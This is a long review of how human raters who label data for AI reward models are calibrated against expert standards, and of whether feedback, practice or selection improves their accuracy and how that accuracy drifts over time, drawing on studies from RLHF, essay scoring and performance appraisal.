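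There is no correct tone for a chatbot, but the company that makes it has a legitimate interest in how it talks. If a rater prefers an excited tone and the designers want a neutral one, the designers can overrule her. The InstructGPT paper is open about this and describes the work as "aligning to our preferences".

Whether a drug dose is correct doesn't depend on what the designers prefer, so the company needs medical experts, and its own researchers usually don't qualify. These experts can still be mistaken. If a rater disagrees with them and can cite a good source, that is useful evidence, so the company should have a way to correct the reference score as well as the rater.

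Offensiveness depends on what the community thinks. Coyne compares labelling it to running a poll, and advises against both reference labels set by the designer and checks on agreement. If a polling firm retrained everyone who gave a surprising answer, its results would be more consistent but would no longer show what the public thinks.

The case against recalibration is strongest when raters are supposed to help decide a contested moral or political question. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer. He thinks the question of who won has a factual answer, but that the public should decide whether the model states it. He compares the raters to a small legislature whose authority depends on its independence from the designers. Selecting raters who agree with the designers, training them on worked examples and overruling them when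 they disagree would all destroy that independence. Experts could still inform such a group without checking its decisions against their own.

The main reply is that most paid raters have no such authority to lose. Coyne holds that raters gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound by them. A few dozen contractors who passed a screening test are neither a random nor a representative sample. If the company leaves their judgements alone, it gets the preferences of the people who happened to take the job, which are no more democratic than the designers' preferences. This reply justifies recalibrating ordinary contractors, but not telling the public afterwards that the model reflects what people want. Coyne warns that companies may use such claims to appear to hand over responsibility that they have kept.

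A single label can also mix several roles. When a rater says that one medical answer is "better", she may be judging its facts, its tone and whether it should have raised a moral issue. Coyne recommends collecting a separate label for each, with raters, instructions and checks chosen to suit it. That costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each label counts in training. But it would let a company recalibrate raters on facts such as the dose without changing their moral views.

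Companies could start with the cheaper step of telling raters whose standard to apply. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that they could reasonably have wondered whether "harmless" meant harmless by the company's standard, their own or the community's. Raters who chose different standards would disagree even if each was careful and consistent. He suggests that such unclear instructions may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low.

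### When raters have no settled view

A rater may also have no opinion for an expert to correct. People often answer questions anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such a label is little evidence of what the rater values or what standard she applies, so a company is wrong to conclude from its difference with an expert's label that her standard is mistaken. The expert's label may not reflect a settled opinion either.

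*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) bases this argument on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked twice, months apart, were barely related. Psychologists later found that people often work out a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Someone may choose A over B when comparing them directly, but score B higher when rating them separately.

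Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four groups. A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. A constructed preference is one the rater has just formed, and it may change with the wording or the occasion. A measurement artefact comes from a misunderstanding or a slip. Only a genuine preference stays much the same when somebody repeats or rewords the question.

They looked for unstable answers in two public datasets. In PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings that Raj used, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored on a scale of 0 to 100. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, they examined three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording.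 A person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, and by no more than 15 points in 70.8%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

They then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given very different scores to the same exchange. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't apply to labels in general, because the researchers picked the cases for being inconsistent and classified them largely by their content, and a greeting, for instance, gives people little to have a preference about.

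When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters also scored requests as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. The researchers conclude that inconsistency pushes verdicts towards leniency rather than averaging out.

Removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not account for the whole 18.6%. A rater who scores almost every request near 100 will also look very consistent, because her scores have little room to vary. That alone could make consistent raters appear harsher. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not prove a label valid, and they have not yet shown that filtering raters by consistency produces a better reward model.

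Defenders of expert standards can reply that a rater with no view on what makes a request harmful is exactly the person who needs to be taught one. If her job is to apply the company's standard, it doesn't matter whether she already had a preference. For vague criteria, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend concrete rubrics with examples, which resembles rater training. The original argument is stronger when the label is meant to record what the rater herself wants. Training would then make her answers more consistent by giving her a preference she did not have, and the company would mistake it for one she already held.

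Experts also need to be tested for whether they agree with their own earlier ratings. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at the same breast biopsies. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A panel that sets a reference score for such a case may reach a different score the second time, and averaging its members' scores reduces only the errors they don't share.

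The basic check is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5% to 8% of each rater's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. If a rater contradicts herself on an item but her colleagues don't, she may need training. If nearly everyone contradicts themselves on it, including the experts, the company should rewrite the question, offer an "unsure" option or drop the item.

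### Some standard is unavoidable

Defenders of expert standards reply to all three arguments that a developer has to choose some standard. A reward model has to learn from something, and raters will disagree whether or not anyone trains them. The developer can take the majority view, average the scores, follow its experts or favour the most consistent raters, and each choice leads to a different model. Leaving the raters alone is also a policy, though an unwritten one. Jafari and colleagues, who criticise expert consensus, agree that averaging is a policy choice and not a neutral calculation.

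An explicit standard is easier to inspect and revise than one that exists only in raters' heads. The rubric that Bentley and colleagues tested is public, as are its earlier versions and the clinicians' ratings. Its developers spent several months collecting comments from clinicians, AI developers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts, among others. Clinicians disagreed 34% of the time on whether a chatbot had properly guided the user to human care, so the researchers single out that part of the rubric for clearer definitions. An explicit standard also makes it harder for a company to blame its raters for what the model does.

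This reply justifies having an explicit standard, but not any particular one. Outsiders can also inspect only what a company publishes. Coyne warns that a standard set entirely by designers lets a few people make decisions that affect everyone. An expert panel that the designers choose has much the same problem.

Jafari and colleagues propose a compromise in which experts would state their approach before scoring, and the company would keep their labels separate and disclose whose approach it used. The company could then choose the approach that suits its product. For a crisis line, it might choose that of psychiatrists who put safety first, so its raters would learn one coherent standard instead of an average that matches none of the psychiatrists' views. The choice is harder for a general chatbot, because the company cannot know whether the next user is in danger or just curious.

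## Whether feedback, practice or selection produces the gain

A frame-of-reference course teaches raters a standard by giving them definitions, practice on examples, the experts' scores, the reasons for those scores and a chance to discuss them. Many projects then test everyone and drop the weakest raters, which can improve the group without teaching anyone. If the remaining raters do well, any of these steps could be responsible, and the time they take differs widely. Experts can score 20 answers once and use those scores with any number of raters, but a live discussion takes up a trainer's time with every new group.

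### Half an hour and twenty essays

*Systems and methods for computer-based training of crowd-sourced raters*, a patent dating back to 2014, describes an online training session that takes about 30 minutes and needs no trainer. The inventor tried such a session on 48 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They needed no qualifications, and none had substantial grading experience. The situation of AI raters is much closer to theirs than to that of students in a psychology laboratory.

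Each trainee scored 20 essays from a college-level writing test on a scale from 1 to 6. A rubric and scored examples were available beside each essay, but trainees typically spent less than five minutes on these materials before they began. After scoring each essay, they saw the correct score. An exact match earned three points, and a score that was off by one earned one point. To pass, a trainee needed 38 of 60 points, for example from ten exact matches and eight scores that were off by one. The session took 32 minutes on average and paid $6.

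The correct scores were averages from 16 experienced raters, who had each worked on this test for at least nine months and scored thousands of essays. Eighteen of the 48 trainees passed, so the company would have paid about $16 in training fees for each rater it could use. Fourteen of the 18 then scored 100 more essays without feedback, all within 30 hours of the training. The inventor compared these 14 with the 16 experienced raters on the same essays.

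| | 14 new raters | 16 experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation with the reference scores | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Spread of raters' average scores (standard deviation) | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Variation in scores due to the essays | 62% | 64% |
| Variation due to differences in severity | 5% | 10% |
| Remaining variation | 34% | 27% |

The new and experienced raters gave similar scores on average. The new raters differed less from one another in severity, but their scores for individual essays were less predictable. For preference labels, the lower predictability matters more than the smaller differences in severity, because a rater's severity usually cancels out when they compare two responses and their other errors do not.

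The gap between 0.77 and 0.88 is probably slightly inflated, because each experienced rater's own scores made up a sixteenth of the reference. The inventor also compared each rater's scores with the quality of a second essay by the same writer, and with the writer's result on a test of reading and reasoning. Neither comparison has this problem, and neither showed a difference between the groups. The new raters' scores also followed essay length less closely than the experienced raters' scores did. This is surprising, because length is an easy substitute for judgement, and encouraging for anyone worried about raters favouring long answers.

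### What selection alone could produce

The 20 essays used to train people were also used to select who could stay, so we can't conclude that half an hour of feedback brought ordinary people most of the way to the experts' standard. If the 14 who stayed would have scored just as well without seeing any correct scores, the feedback recalibrated nobody, and the process only selected people who already shared that standard.

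Some of the results fit well with the explanation that people arrive with different abilities and the session measures them. Time spent reading the instructions was not associated with success in the session, but points earned in the session correlated with later accuracy at 0.73 among the 14 people. The seven with the most points had a median correlation of 0.82 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for the seven with the fewest.

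A calculation with invented starting values shows how far selection could go. Suppose that the feedback taught nobody anything, and that the 48 workers arrived with correlations that averaged 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10. In a bell curve, the top 18 of 48 lie on average 1.01 standard deviations above the middle. If the test predicts later accuracy with a correlation of 0.73, the average among those who pass is

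0.70 + 0.73 × 1.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.77

This matches the actual result without assuming any learning. Nobody knows whether 0.70 is the right starting point. If the workers started at 0.55, most of the gain would need another explanation.

The inventor thought that the trainees had learned to use the scale, and pointed to a 1961 experiment in which 53 readers from several professions scored 300 essays without training. On a nine-point scale, 94% of those essays received at least seven different scores. The 14 new raters' scores for any one essay never spanned more than three neighbouring points. This comparison is weak evidence of learning, because 53 people will produce more different scores than 14, a nine-point scale gives them more scores to choose from, and nobody had removed the 1961 readers with unusual opinions.

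Improvement during the session would be better evidence. The patent suggests plotting each trainee's points against the order of the essays and measuring the slope. If trainees see the essays in random order, an upward slope means they are getting better, although the improvement could come from practice rather than from the correct scores.

To separate these explanations, a study needs a second, randomly chosen group that scores the same 20 essays without seeing the correct scores. Everyone then has to score the 100 new essays, including raters who would normally have failed. If feedback helps, comparing only those who pass would understate its benefit, because it would help some weaker raters pass and they would lower their group's average. A third group that scores only the new essays would show what practice adds.

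### Taking the course apart

Research on training people to rate employees has come closer to this design. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) separated a frame-of-reference course into its instructional content, the practice ratings and the feedback on those ratings. Repeated practice made raters more accurate, and feedback strengthened the effect. The instructional content made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

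*Rater training* criticises earlier experiments for using weak control groups, which make almost any course look effective. The untrained students in Gorman's experiment, for example, did no practice ratings. Some of the average benefit in the 2012 review may therefore come from practice, which a working rater gets from the first day even without a course.

A lesson can increase agreement without improving accuracy if it leads everyone to make the same error. This may have happened when Gorman's trained students scored the weak man too low. A company that checked its new course only by measuring agreement would count such a result as a success.

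An older experiment seems to contradict these findings. Cesare and Dickinson (1995), in *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback on the Accuracy*, randomly assigned 99 students to nine groups of 11. A third of the students took a frame-of-reference course, a third took a similar course in which the trainer also thought aloud while judging, and a third had only basic instructions. Within each third, students practised on zero, one or three videos. The next day, everyone rated seven people on video for how they analysed a problem, solved it and treated an employee.

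The courses made the ratings more accurate, but extra practice did not. On a five-point scale, students without a course rated people 0.43 points too high on average. The frame-of-reference course reduced this to 0.18 and the thinking-aloud course to 0.20. Much of the gain therefore came from reducing leniency, but the published averages suggest that comparisons between people also improved. After each group's overall leniency is subtracted, the standard deviation of its average errors across the seven people rated was 0.34 points without a course, 0.27 after the frame-of-reference course and 0.24 after the thinking-aloud course.

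The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Students on the two courses watched a demonstration video, then heard the experts' scores for it, the reasons, and a group discussion, even if they did no further practice. Any gain from that first example with expert feedback is therefore counted as an effect of the course, and the "practice" groups show only what further examples add. Students who practised without taking a course received no expert scores. The remaining disagreement is about practice. McCusker and Hauenstein found that repeated practice helped, while Cesare and Dickinson found no benefit from up to three videos, though with 11 people in each group they could easily have missed a moderate one.

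Two dissertations also point to feedback. In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Components of Frame-of-Reference Training and Their Effects* (Hartog, 1991), 250 students in 12 college classes took versions of the training that each left out a different component. Hartog attributed the best results to the combination of discussion with the experts' scores and reasons. She assigned only two whole classes to each version, so differences between classes could explain some of her results. In *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* (2000), one group received numerical feedback on its accuracy but no lecture, and this feedback alone improved some kinds of accuracy.

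### Whether a correct score is enough

The crowd workers' feedback was only a number, with no explanation of what they had missed. *Feedback on teachers' text assessment* reports a randomised test of feedback that also gave no explanation, with 181 student teachers and 114 experienced teachers in Germany. Each participant scored ten newspaper articles by eighth-graders on overall quality, content, style and mechanics. After each of the first five texts, one group saw a chart comparing its scores with the experts' scores. A second group saw a single chart after the fifth text, comparing its average scores with the experts' averages. The third group received no feedback.

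Feedback made the teachers more interested in the task but no more accurate on the last five texts. Practice did not help either, since accuracy was about the same on the second five texts as on the first. The teachers who saw a chart after every text matched the experts' overall score slightly less often than the others, but the researchers advise against giving much weight to one difference among many.

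Several things could explain why these teachers showed no improvement. They had detailed rubrics and examples from the start, and their average overall score was already close to the experts', so most of them saw no large gap to correct. They still gave the wrong score to many individual texts, but a chart doesn't show why a text deserves a 3. Five texts is also few compared with the multi-day courses that raised accuracy, where participants compared their scores with the experts' more than 50 times. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, so it could have missed a small benefit from feedback.

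*Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) tested feedback that included explanations as well as scores. In two experiments, all newly trained raters except a control group received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored. The feedback was either a text that explained the correct score or a form that marked the response's strengths and weaknesses. Feedback made raters more accurate, and the form worked at least as well as the text. This is good evidence that feedback itself produced the gain, because the control group also practised and differed only in not receiving feedback.

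Experts can fill in such a form faster than they can write a paragraph. Ticking "the argument contradicts itself" takes a few seconds and still tells the rater what to look for. Raters seem to want similar feedback. In *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback*, a survey of people who score tests, raters considered feedback on accuracy useful when it was immediate and concise and told them why their score was wrong. These opinions are not evidence that feedback works, but raters who find it useless will probably stop reading it.

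Attali also proposed a way to get the explanations without a special panel. The software picks some responses as future feedback items, and a group of raters scores and comments on them during ordinary work. It then summarises their scores and comments for everyone else who scores those responses. An explanation for one response can therefore reach hundreds of raters, and raters keep producing new explanations as they work.

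However, raters learn the standard of the group that supplied the feedback. If most of that group favours longer answers, raters who had judged correctly will learn to judge wrongly. Experts could guard against this by reviewing the summaries before raters see them, which should take less time than writing every explanation themselves.

Raters also seem to benefit from giving their own score before they see the correct one. *Feedback on teachers' text assessment* describes a 2021 experiment by Rethinasamy in which some raters only read examples together with the experts' scores, while others scored the examples first and then compared their scores with the experts'. The raters who scored first were more accurate straight after the training. This supports similar advice from Edwards and colleagues, and it requires no extra work from the experts.

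### Learning alone or in a group

Live discussion is the most expensive part of a course. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 raters at the Georgia Center for Assessment, which scores writing tests for schools, to train in groups or at their own pace. Of these, 62 finished. Both kinds of training used the same materials. For each of four criteria, raters studied 18 essays with notes that explained the scores, then practised on ten more. The groups discussed the essays with a trainer at every stage, while the others worked alone and met a trainer individually twice. Everyone then scored the same 50 essays.

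Raczynski expected group training to work better than self-paced training, because group members could learn from one another as well as from the trainer. The results were nearly identical. Raters in both conditions gave the same score as the experts for organisation about 76% of the time. For style, they did so 74% of the time after group training and 73% after self-paced training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

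He also thought that discussion would help most with difficult essays, which he identified as those on which the four experts had disagreed before settling on a score. These essays were harder for self-paced raters, who matched the experts' score for ideas 79% of the time when the experts had been unanimous and 63% of the time when they had differed by a point. But group discussion did not make the difficult essays easier. For organisation, the group-trained raters' accuracy fell more steeply on these essays than the self-paced raters' did, though that result was only just significant and was one of several comparisons.

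The experiment is good evidence that people with a well-annotated set of examples gain little from discussing them in a group, which suits companies whose raters work from home. It does not show that either kind of training worked, because every rater was trained. All of the raters had also scored essays for the centre before, and novices may need more help.

Talking to an expert individually may help, however. Raczynski's self-paced raters still had two meetings with a trainer, so his result does not support removing the trainer altogether. *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training on Raters' Essay Scoring Accuracy* (2020) tested whether mentoring helps new raters. According to the German researchers' summary, all the participants received feedback over several days on how their scores compared with the experts', and some also discussed it with a mentor.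 Both groups became more accurate, but the mentored raters improved more. A sensible compromise would be to let everyone train alone and offer a conversation with an expert to those whose errors persist.

### Which examples to show

If raters learn from a few examples, the experts' choice of examples should matter. Computer scientists have studied this as machine teaching, in which a program selects the examples that a person sees. *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2014) presents STRICT, a method for teaching online workers to sort images.

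STRICT assumes that a learner always has some rule, or hypothesis, in mind. She keeps it as long as the examples fit. When one contradicts it, she switches to another rule at random, and is less likely to pick one that earlier examples have contradicted. Older methods assumed that people drop a wrong rule for good after a single counterexample. STRICT allows them to return to it, since they may forget the counterexample or not be convinced by it.

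Each rule starts with a weight, and each example that contradicts it multiplies that weight by a number between 0 and 1. The multiplier is smaller if the rule gave its wrong answer confidently. The chance that the learner holds a particular rule is its weight divided by the total weight of all the rules. STRICT then gives a set of examples this value:

value = sum over all rules of (starting weight − weight after the examples) × error rate

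A rule's error rate is the share of reference items it gets wrong, so the correct rule adds nothing to the sum. Examples are therefore valuable if they discredit rules that are both common and often wrong. Finding the smallest set of examples that teaches well enough is too hard to compute in general. STRICT instead uses a greedy method, which picks the most valuable example first, then the one that adds the most to it, and so on.

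Singla and colleagues worked with images, but the same arithmetic applies to a rater who compares chatbot answers. Suppose that she is equally likely to begin with any of four rules, so each has a weight of 0.25. One is the experts' rule. The others are to pick the longer answer, the more confident one, or the one with the fancier layout, and these are wrong on 40%, 30% and 20% of pairs. Her expected error rate is 22.5%. Suppose also that each contradiction reduces a rule's weight to a tenth. The experts have three pairs to show her:

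| Pair | Wrong rules it contradicts | Value as the first example | Value added after pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 2 | Length and layout | 0.135 | |
| 3 | Confidence and layout | 0.113 | 0.072 |

The method starts with pair 2. Pair 1 would then teach her almost nothing, because she has already seen that longer answers can be worse. Pair 3 comes next, since no pair has yet challenged the rule about confidence. Her expected error rate is about 6% after pairs 2 and 3, compared with about 15% after pairs 1 and 2. A pair in which the better answer is also longer, more confident and better laid out would teach her nothing, because every rule gives the right result.

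Singla and colleagues proved a limit on how many more examples the greedy method, STRICT, needs than a perfect teacher. If a perfect teacher could reach a very low error rate with N examples, STRICT reaches a somewhat higher error rate with at most N times a logarithmic factor. For example, if the correct rule has a starting weight of 0.25, STRICT needs at most about 4.4 times as many examples to reach a 5% error rate as a perfect teacher would need to reach about 0.6%.

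The program needs information about which wrong rules people use. For one task, telling butterflies from moths, the researchers asked 60 workers to label 160 images and used software to estimate each worker's dividing line between the two. A company with old preference labels could similarly check how often each rater picked the longer or more confident answer when the experts preferred the other one.

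The experiments on the STRICT teaching method used 1,600 Mechanical Turk workers, who learned to recognise invented insects, butterflies or an endangered woodpecker. Workers guessed what each teaching image showed and then saw the right answer. Afterwards they classified new images without feedback. On all three tasks, workers taught by STRICT made fewer mistakes than workers who had no teaching, and longer teaching helped more. Workers did not need a pass mark to go from the teaching to the test, so selection does not explain the improvement. Online workers can therefore learn from a short period of feedback, at least when the categories are factual.

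Teaching the raters mattered more than the choice of examples. STRICT did better than randomly chosen examples on the insects (p = 0.05), but the evidence for a difference on the woodpeckers was weaker (p = 0.07). A company that doesn't know which rules its raters follow could reasonably use random examples instead.

A fixed list also cannot adapt to a particular learner's mistakes. In *Becoming the Expert*, Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015) used a program that updated its estimate of each person's knowledge after every answer, then picked the image that should most reduce that person's future mistakes. They taught people to recognise Chinese characters, butterflies, seabed life and leaves from between 9 and 15 images. Average scores on new images were 73% with this method, 67% with random images and 64% with a fixed list that the same program had drawn up in advance, assuming every answer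 would be correct.

The worst method, at 58%, repeatedly showed people the single most typical image of each category. They did well during teaching but could not recognise less typical cases afterwards. Raters trained on one perfect example of each score may have the same problem. The result also fits the advice to include examples close to a cutoff, although STRICT began with easy images and moved on to harder ones.

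In all of these tasks, a fairly simple rule could give the correct answer. Whether a chatbot's reply is helpful may depend on many things, in which case no short list of rules will include the right one. The method should work best on narrow errors, such as favouring longer replies, where the experts can easily find counterexamples.

### How little the experts need to supply

The smallest expert contribution with reasonable support is a set of reference items with agreed scores and brief reasons, shown to raters immediately after they give their own scores. The experts don't have to lecture, and most don't have to meet the raters. Five items with scores but no reasons didn't help the German teachers. Twenty may have been enough for the crowd workers, but only if the workers learned from the items. A few dozen varied items, including some that correct the raters' most common mistakes, would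 be a safer starting point.

A company can start with such a set of expert-scored items even if it doubts that feedback works, because the same items can be used to test raters. Once the experts have agreed on the correct scores, showing them to raters costs almost nothing extra. Whether feedback works matters more when the company is considering paying for mentors or long courses, or wants to improve the raters it already employs, since selection can only replace them.

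An experiment on preference labels could settle how much each step contributes. About 400 new raters would first judge 50 pairs of answers without feedback, to show how accurate they were on arrival. The researchers would then divide them at random into four groups of 100:

- The first group would go straight to the final test.
- The second would practise on 40 more pairs.
- The third would practise on the same pairs and see the experts' choice after each one.
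- The fourth would also see the experts' reason.

Everyone, including those who did badly, would finish by judging 100 new pairs. The difference between the first two groups would show the effect of practice. The difference between the second and third would show the effect of the correct answer, and the difference between the third and fourth would show the effect of the reason. To measure selection, the researchers would take the people in the second group who did best on the first 50 pairs and compare their final accuracy with the whole group's. Choosing people by a test taken before any training would keep the researchers from confusing ability with learning.

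If raters' accuracy on the final pairs has a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points, groups of 100 would detect a three-point difference four times out of five. The crowd workers who finished all their sessions earned $36 each, and paying 400 raters at that rate would cost $14,400. The experts would need to agree on 190 pairs and write reasons for 40 of them. A buyer with a $500,000 labelling contract could run the experiment for about 3% of its budget, plus the experts' time, before deciding whether to spend the rest of its training money on teaching raters or testing more applicants.

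## How long the effect of training lasts

Raters can lose the benefit of training in two ways. A rater who takes three weeks off may forget what a 4 looks like and need a refresher when she comes back. A rater who scores every day may slowly change what she counts as a 4 without noticing, which researchers call rater drift. To catch this, a colleague needs to check her work as she goes along.

### From three days to two months

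The shortest interval with good evidence is a few working days. Raters of the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school, must pass a calibration test on essays with known scores before marking real ones. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) studied how often raters need to take this test. Forty-six experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays. The effect of the first day's calibration lasted through at least three scoring days, so Wendler and colleagues concluded that daily calibration may be unnecessary and that calibrating less often is unlikely to reduce accuracy.

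These raters already knew the standard well, and the test only reminded them of it. A novice who had just learned it could lose it sooner. The result may also depend on the type of essay question, and the mix of strong and weak essays differed slightly from what raters see in ordinary work.

The evidence on effects after two weeks comes from experiments in which people took a course and then did no rating. *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (Gorman and Rentsch, 2016) tested raters right after frame-of-reference training and again two weeks later. At the second test, training still improved the ratings and how closely the raters' mental picture of good performance matched the experts'. This agrees with the two-week result in Roch and O'Sullivan's *Frame of reference rater training issues*. Observation training improved recall in their experiment, but it probably matters less for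 AI raters, because most of them can see the answer while they judge it.

*Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* reports a month-long trial with 36 physical therapists in Japan who had never examined students. They watched videos of a student testing the strength of a patient's hip muscles and scored 15 items from 0 to 2. A randomly chosen group then took two 90-minute training sessions over Zoom, while the others studied the rubric on their own. The figures below are weighted kappas between the therapists' scores and the correct ones.

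| | Before | Just after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trained | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| All untrained | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Trained, less accurate at the start | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Untrained, less accurate at the start | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Trained, more accurate at the start | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Untrained, more accurate at the start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

After a month, the trained group had kept three quarters of its gain, while the untrained group had lost nearly all of its smaller gain. But the test of whether the two groups changed differently over time gave a p-value of 0.16, so in the full sample the difference could be due to chance. Among the 25 people who began with a kappa below 0.6, the same test gave a p-value of 0.02. The 11 who began above 0.6 showed no gain from the course, but they were too few to rule out a modest benefit.

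A flaw in the design makes the one-month result hard to interpret. The test straight after training used new videos, but the test a month later reused three that everyone had already scored. The trained group had also rewatched two of those three during the course and discussed them with a facilitator. Some of what they retained may therefore have been the answers for those videos.

The only result from two months after training is negative. Newble and colleagues (1980), as summarised by Thampy and colleagues, had 18 examiners score videos of students examining a patient's legs. One group had no training, another had a 30-minute session on the criteria, and a third had that session plus two hours of group analysis of a video. When all of them scored the same videos two months later, training had made no significant difference to how well they agreed with one another. But nobody tested them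 straight after the training, so it may never have worked. With an average of six examiners per group, the study could also have missed anything smaller than a large effect.

Holmboe's four-day course had a longer follow-up, but the change it found after eight months was in strictness.

### What a break does to working raters

Experiments with a single delay show whether some of the benefit survives, but not how quickly the rest disappears. Working raters take breaks of many different lengths, so their records can show how accuracy changes as the break gets longer. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, found that the more days GRE raters had gone without scoring, the less accurately they scored when they returned. Finn, Arslan and Walsh (2020), in *Applying Cognitive Theory to the Human Essay Rating Process*, found that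 accuracy on TOEFL essays also fell after longer gaps, both on the calibration essays that raters score before a session and on essays seeded among the students' real ones.

The loss on seeded essays is the more worrying of these results because the raters had already done their calibration essays by then, so a short warm-up apparently doesn't fully reverse the effect of a break. But the breaks were not randomly assigned. Raters who stay away for weeks may be less committed or less skilled than those who score steadily, which could explain part of the difference.

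In *Computational Cognitive Modeling of Human Calibration and Validity Response Scoring*, Walsh, Arslan and Finn (2021) tried to predict the loss of skill. They applied the Predictive Performance Equation, a general model of how people gain and lose skills, to more than 23,000 GRE rating sessions. The model assumes that skill grows with practice and declines with the time since that practice, and they found support for this in the raters' data.

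The model has three parts:

strength = N^c × T^(−d)

d = b + m × average of 1 / ln(gap + 2.718)

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp((τ − strength) / s))

N is the number of practice sessions so far. T is the average time since those sessions, with recent ones counting for more. The exponent c determines how fast people learn, and d determines how fast they forget. The second line makes d depend on the gaps between practice sessions, so that people who spread out their practice forget more slowly. The third line turns strength into the probability of a correct score, which is 50% when strength equals τ. The value of s determines how sharply this probability changes with strength.

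Suppose one rater practises on five consecutive days and another practises once a week for five weeks. This example uses the invented values c = 0.1, b = 0.024, m = 0.1, τ = 0.63 and s = 0.4. Time is in days, and each session's weight in T is its age to the power of −0.6.

For the first rater, d is about 0.10. The day after her last session, T is 2.5 days, her strength is 5^0.1 × 2.5^(−0.10), or about 1.07, and her accuracy is 75%. Thirty days after her last session, T is 32 days, her strength is 0.83 and her accuracy is 62%. The same calculation for both raters gives:

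| Time since last session | Five sessions on consecutive days | Five sessions a week apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 75% | 73% |
| 7 days | 69% | 70% |
| 30 days | 62% | 67% |

The rater who crammed does slightly better the next day but clearly worse a month later. A company that tests its raters at the end of a one-week course would therefore wrongly conclude that cramming works better. Nearly half of the first rater's decline over the month happens in the first week, so a delay of a few days does more harm at the beginning of a break than at the end.

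Walsh and colleagues propose using such a model to set each rater's training requirements. With the invented values, a company that wanted accuracy of at least 65% would have to retrain the first rater after about 16 days off, but could wait until about 60 days off for the second. In practice, the company would need enough seeded items to estimate the values for its own raters and tasks.

### When the trainer stops checking

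Some apparent forgetting happens within a day. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, hired 18 students to record what mothers and children did in a video, using a 26-category code. The students trained for one session a day, with feedback, until they matched the reference coding at least 70% of the time on two consecutive days. They then worked without feedback while the researchers secretly compared their coding with the reference.

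Students' agreement with the reference fell by an average of 16% in the first session after training, then stayed fairly steady. The size of the drop did not differ reliably between students who were told to expect no checks, those told to expect random checks of about 20% of their sheets, and those told that checks would take place only in sessions announced beforehand. With six students in each group, a small benefit from random checks could have gone undetected. The students with announced checks did better in the checked sessions than in the ones before and after.

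The students probably did worse because they no longer got feedback and made less effort, since people don't forget a sixth of what they know overnight. The rule for ending training probably also contributed. A student could finish after two lucky days, or two days of easy footage, and her results would then fall even if her skill had not changed. Taplin and Reid found that agreement was lower on more complex footage, with a correlation of −0.52 between complexity and agreement.

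Whatever the cause, a rater's score on the last day of training overstates how accurately she will work afterwards. Taplin and Reid suggest training people beyond the level the work requires. If AI raters lost the same 16%, a company that needed 80% accuracy would have to train them to about 95%, which raters can't reach on many tasks. The results from the announced checks also show why seeded items should look like ordinary work, since raters who recognise a test may take more care over it than over the items around it.

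### Drift over months and years

The students' coding stayed level after the first drop, but the study followed only about a week of their unsupervised work. *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2015) covers a longer period, with two years of scores for lessons taught by 458 middle-school teachers. Raters' severity changed most in their first days of scoring but kept changing for nearly the whole two years, and the differences between raters grew. Still, this drift explained only a modest part of the variation in scores. Lasting differences between raters and their errors on particular lessons explained more.

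Scoring was much more stable in a large school testing programme. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) compared raters' scores with experts' scores for the same answers in three successive years. Raters' standards hardly changed for mathematics and became slightly stricter for short English answers. For essays, they became slightly stricter on some criteria and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

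This is reassuring about the programme as a whole, but not necessarily about each rater. If half the raters became stricter and half more lenient, the average would not move. The effect on students' results was also small partly because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Measurement Incorporated was reporting on its own scoring, which gave it a reason to look for stability, although the work appeared in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*.

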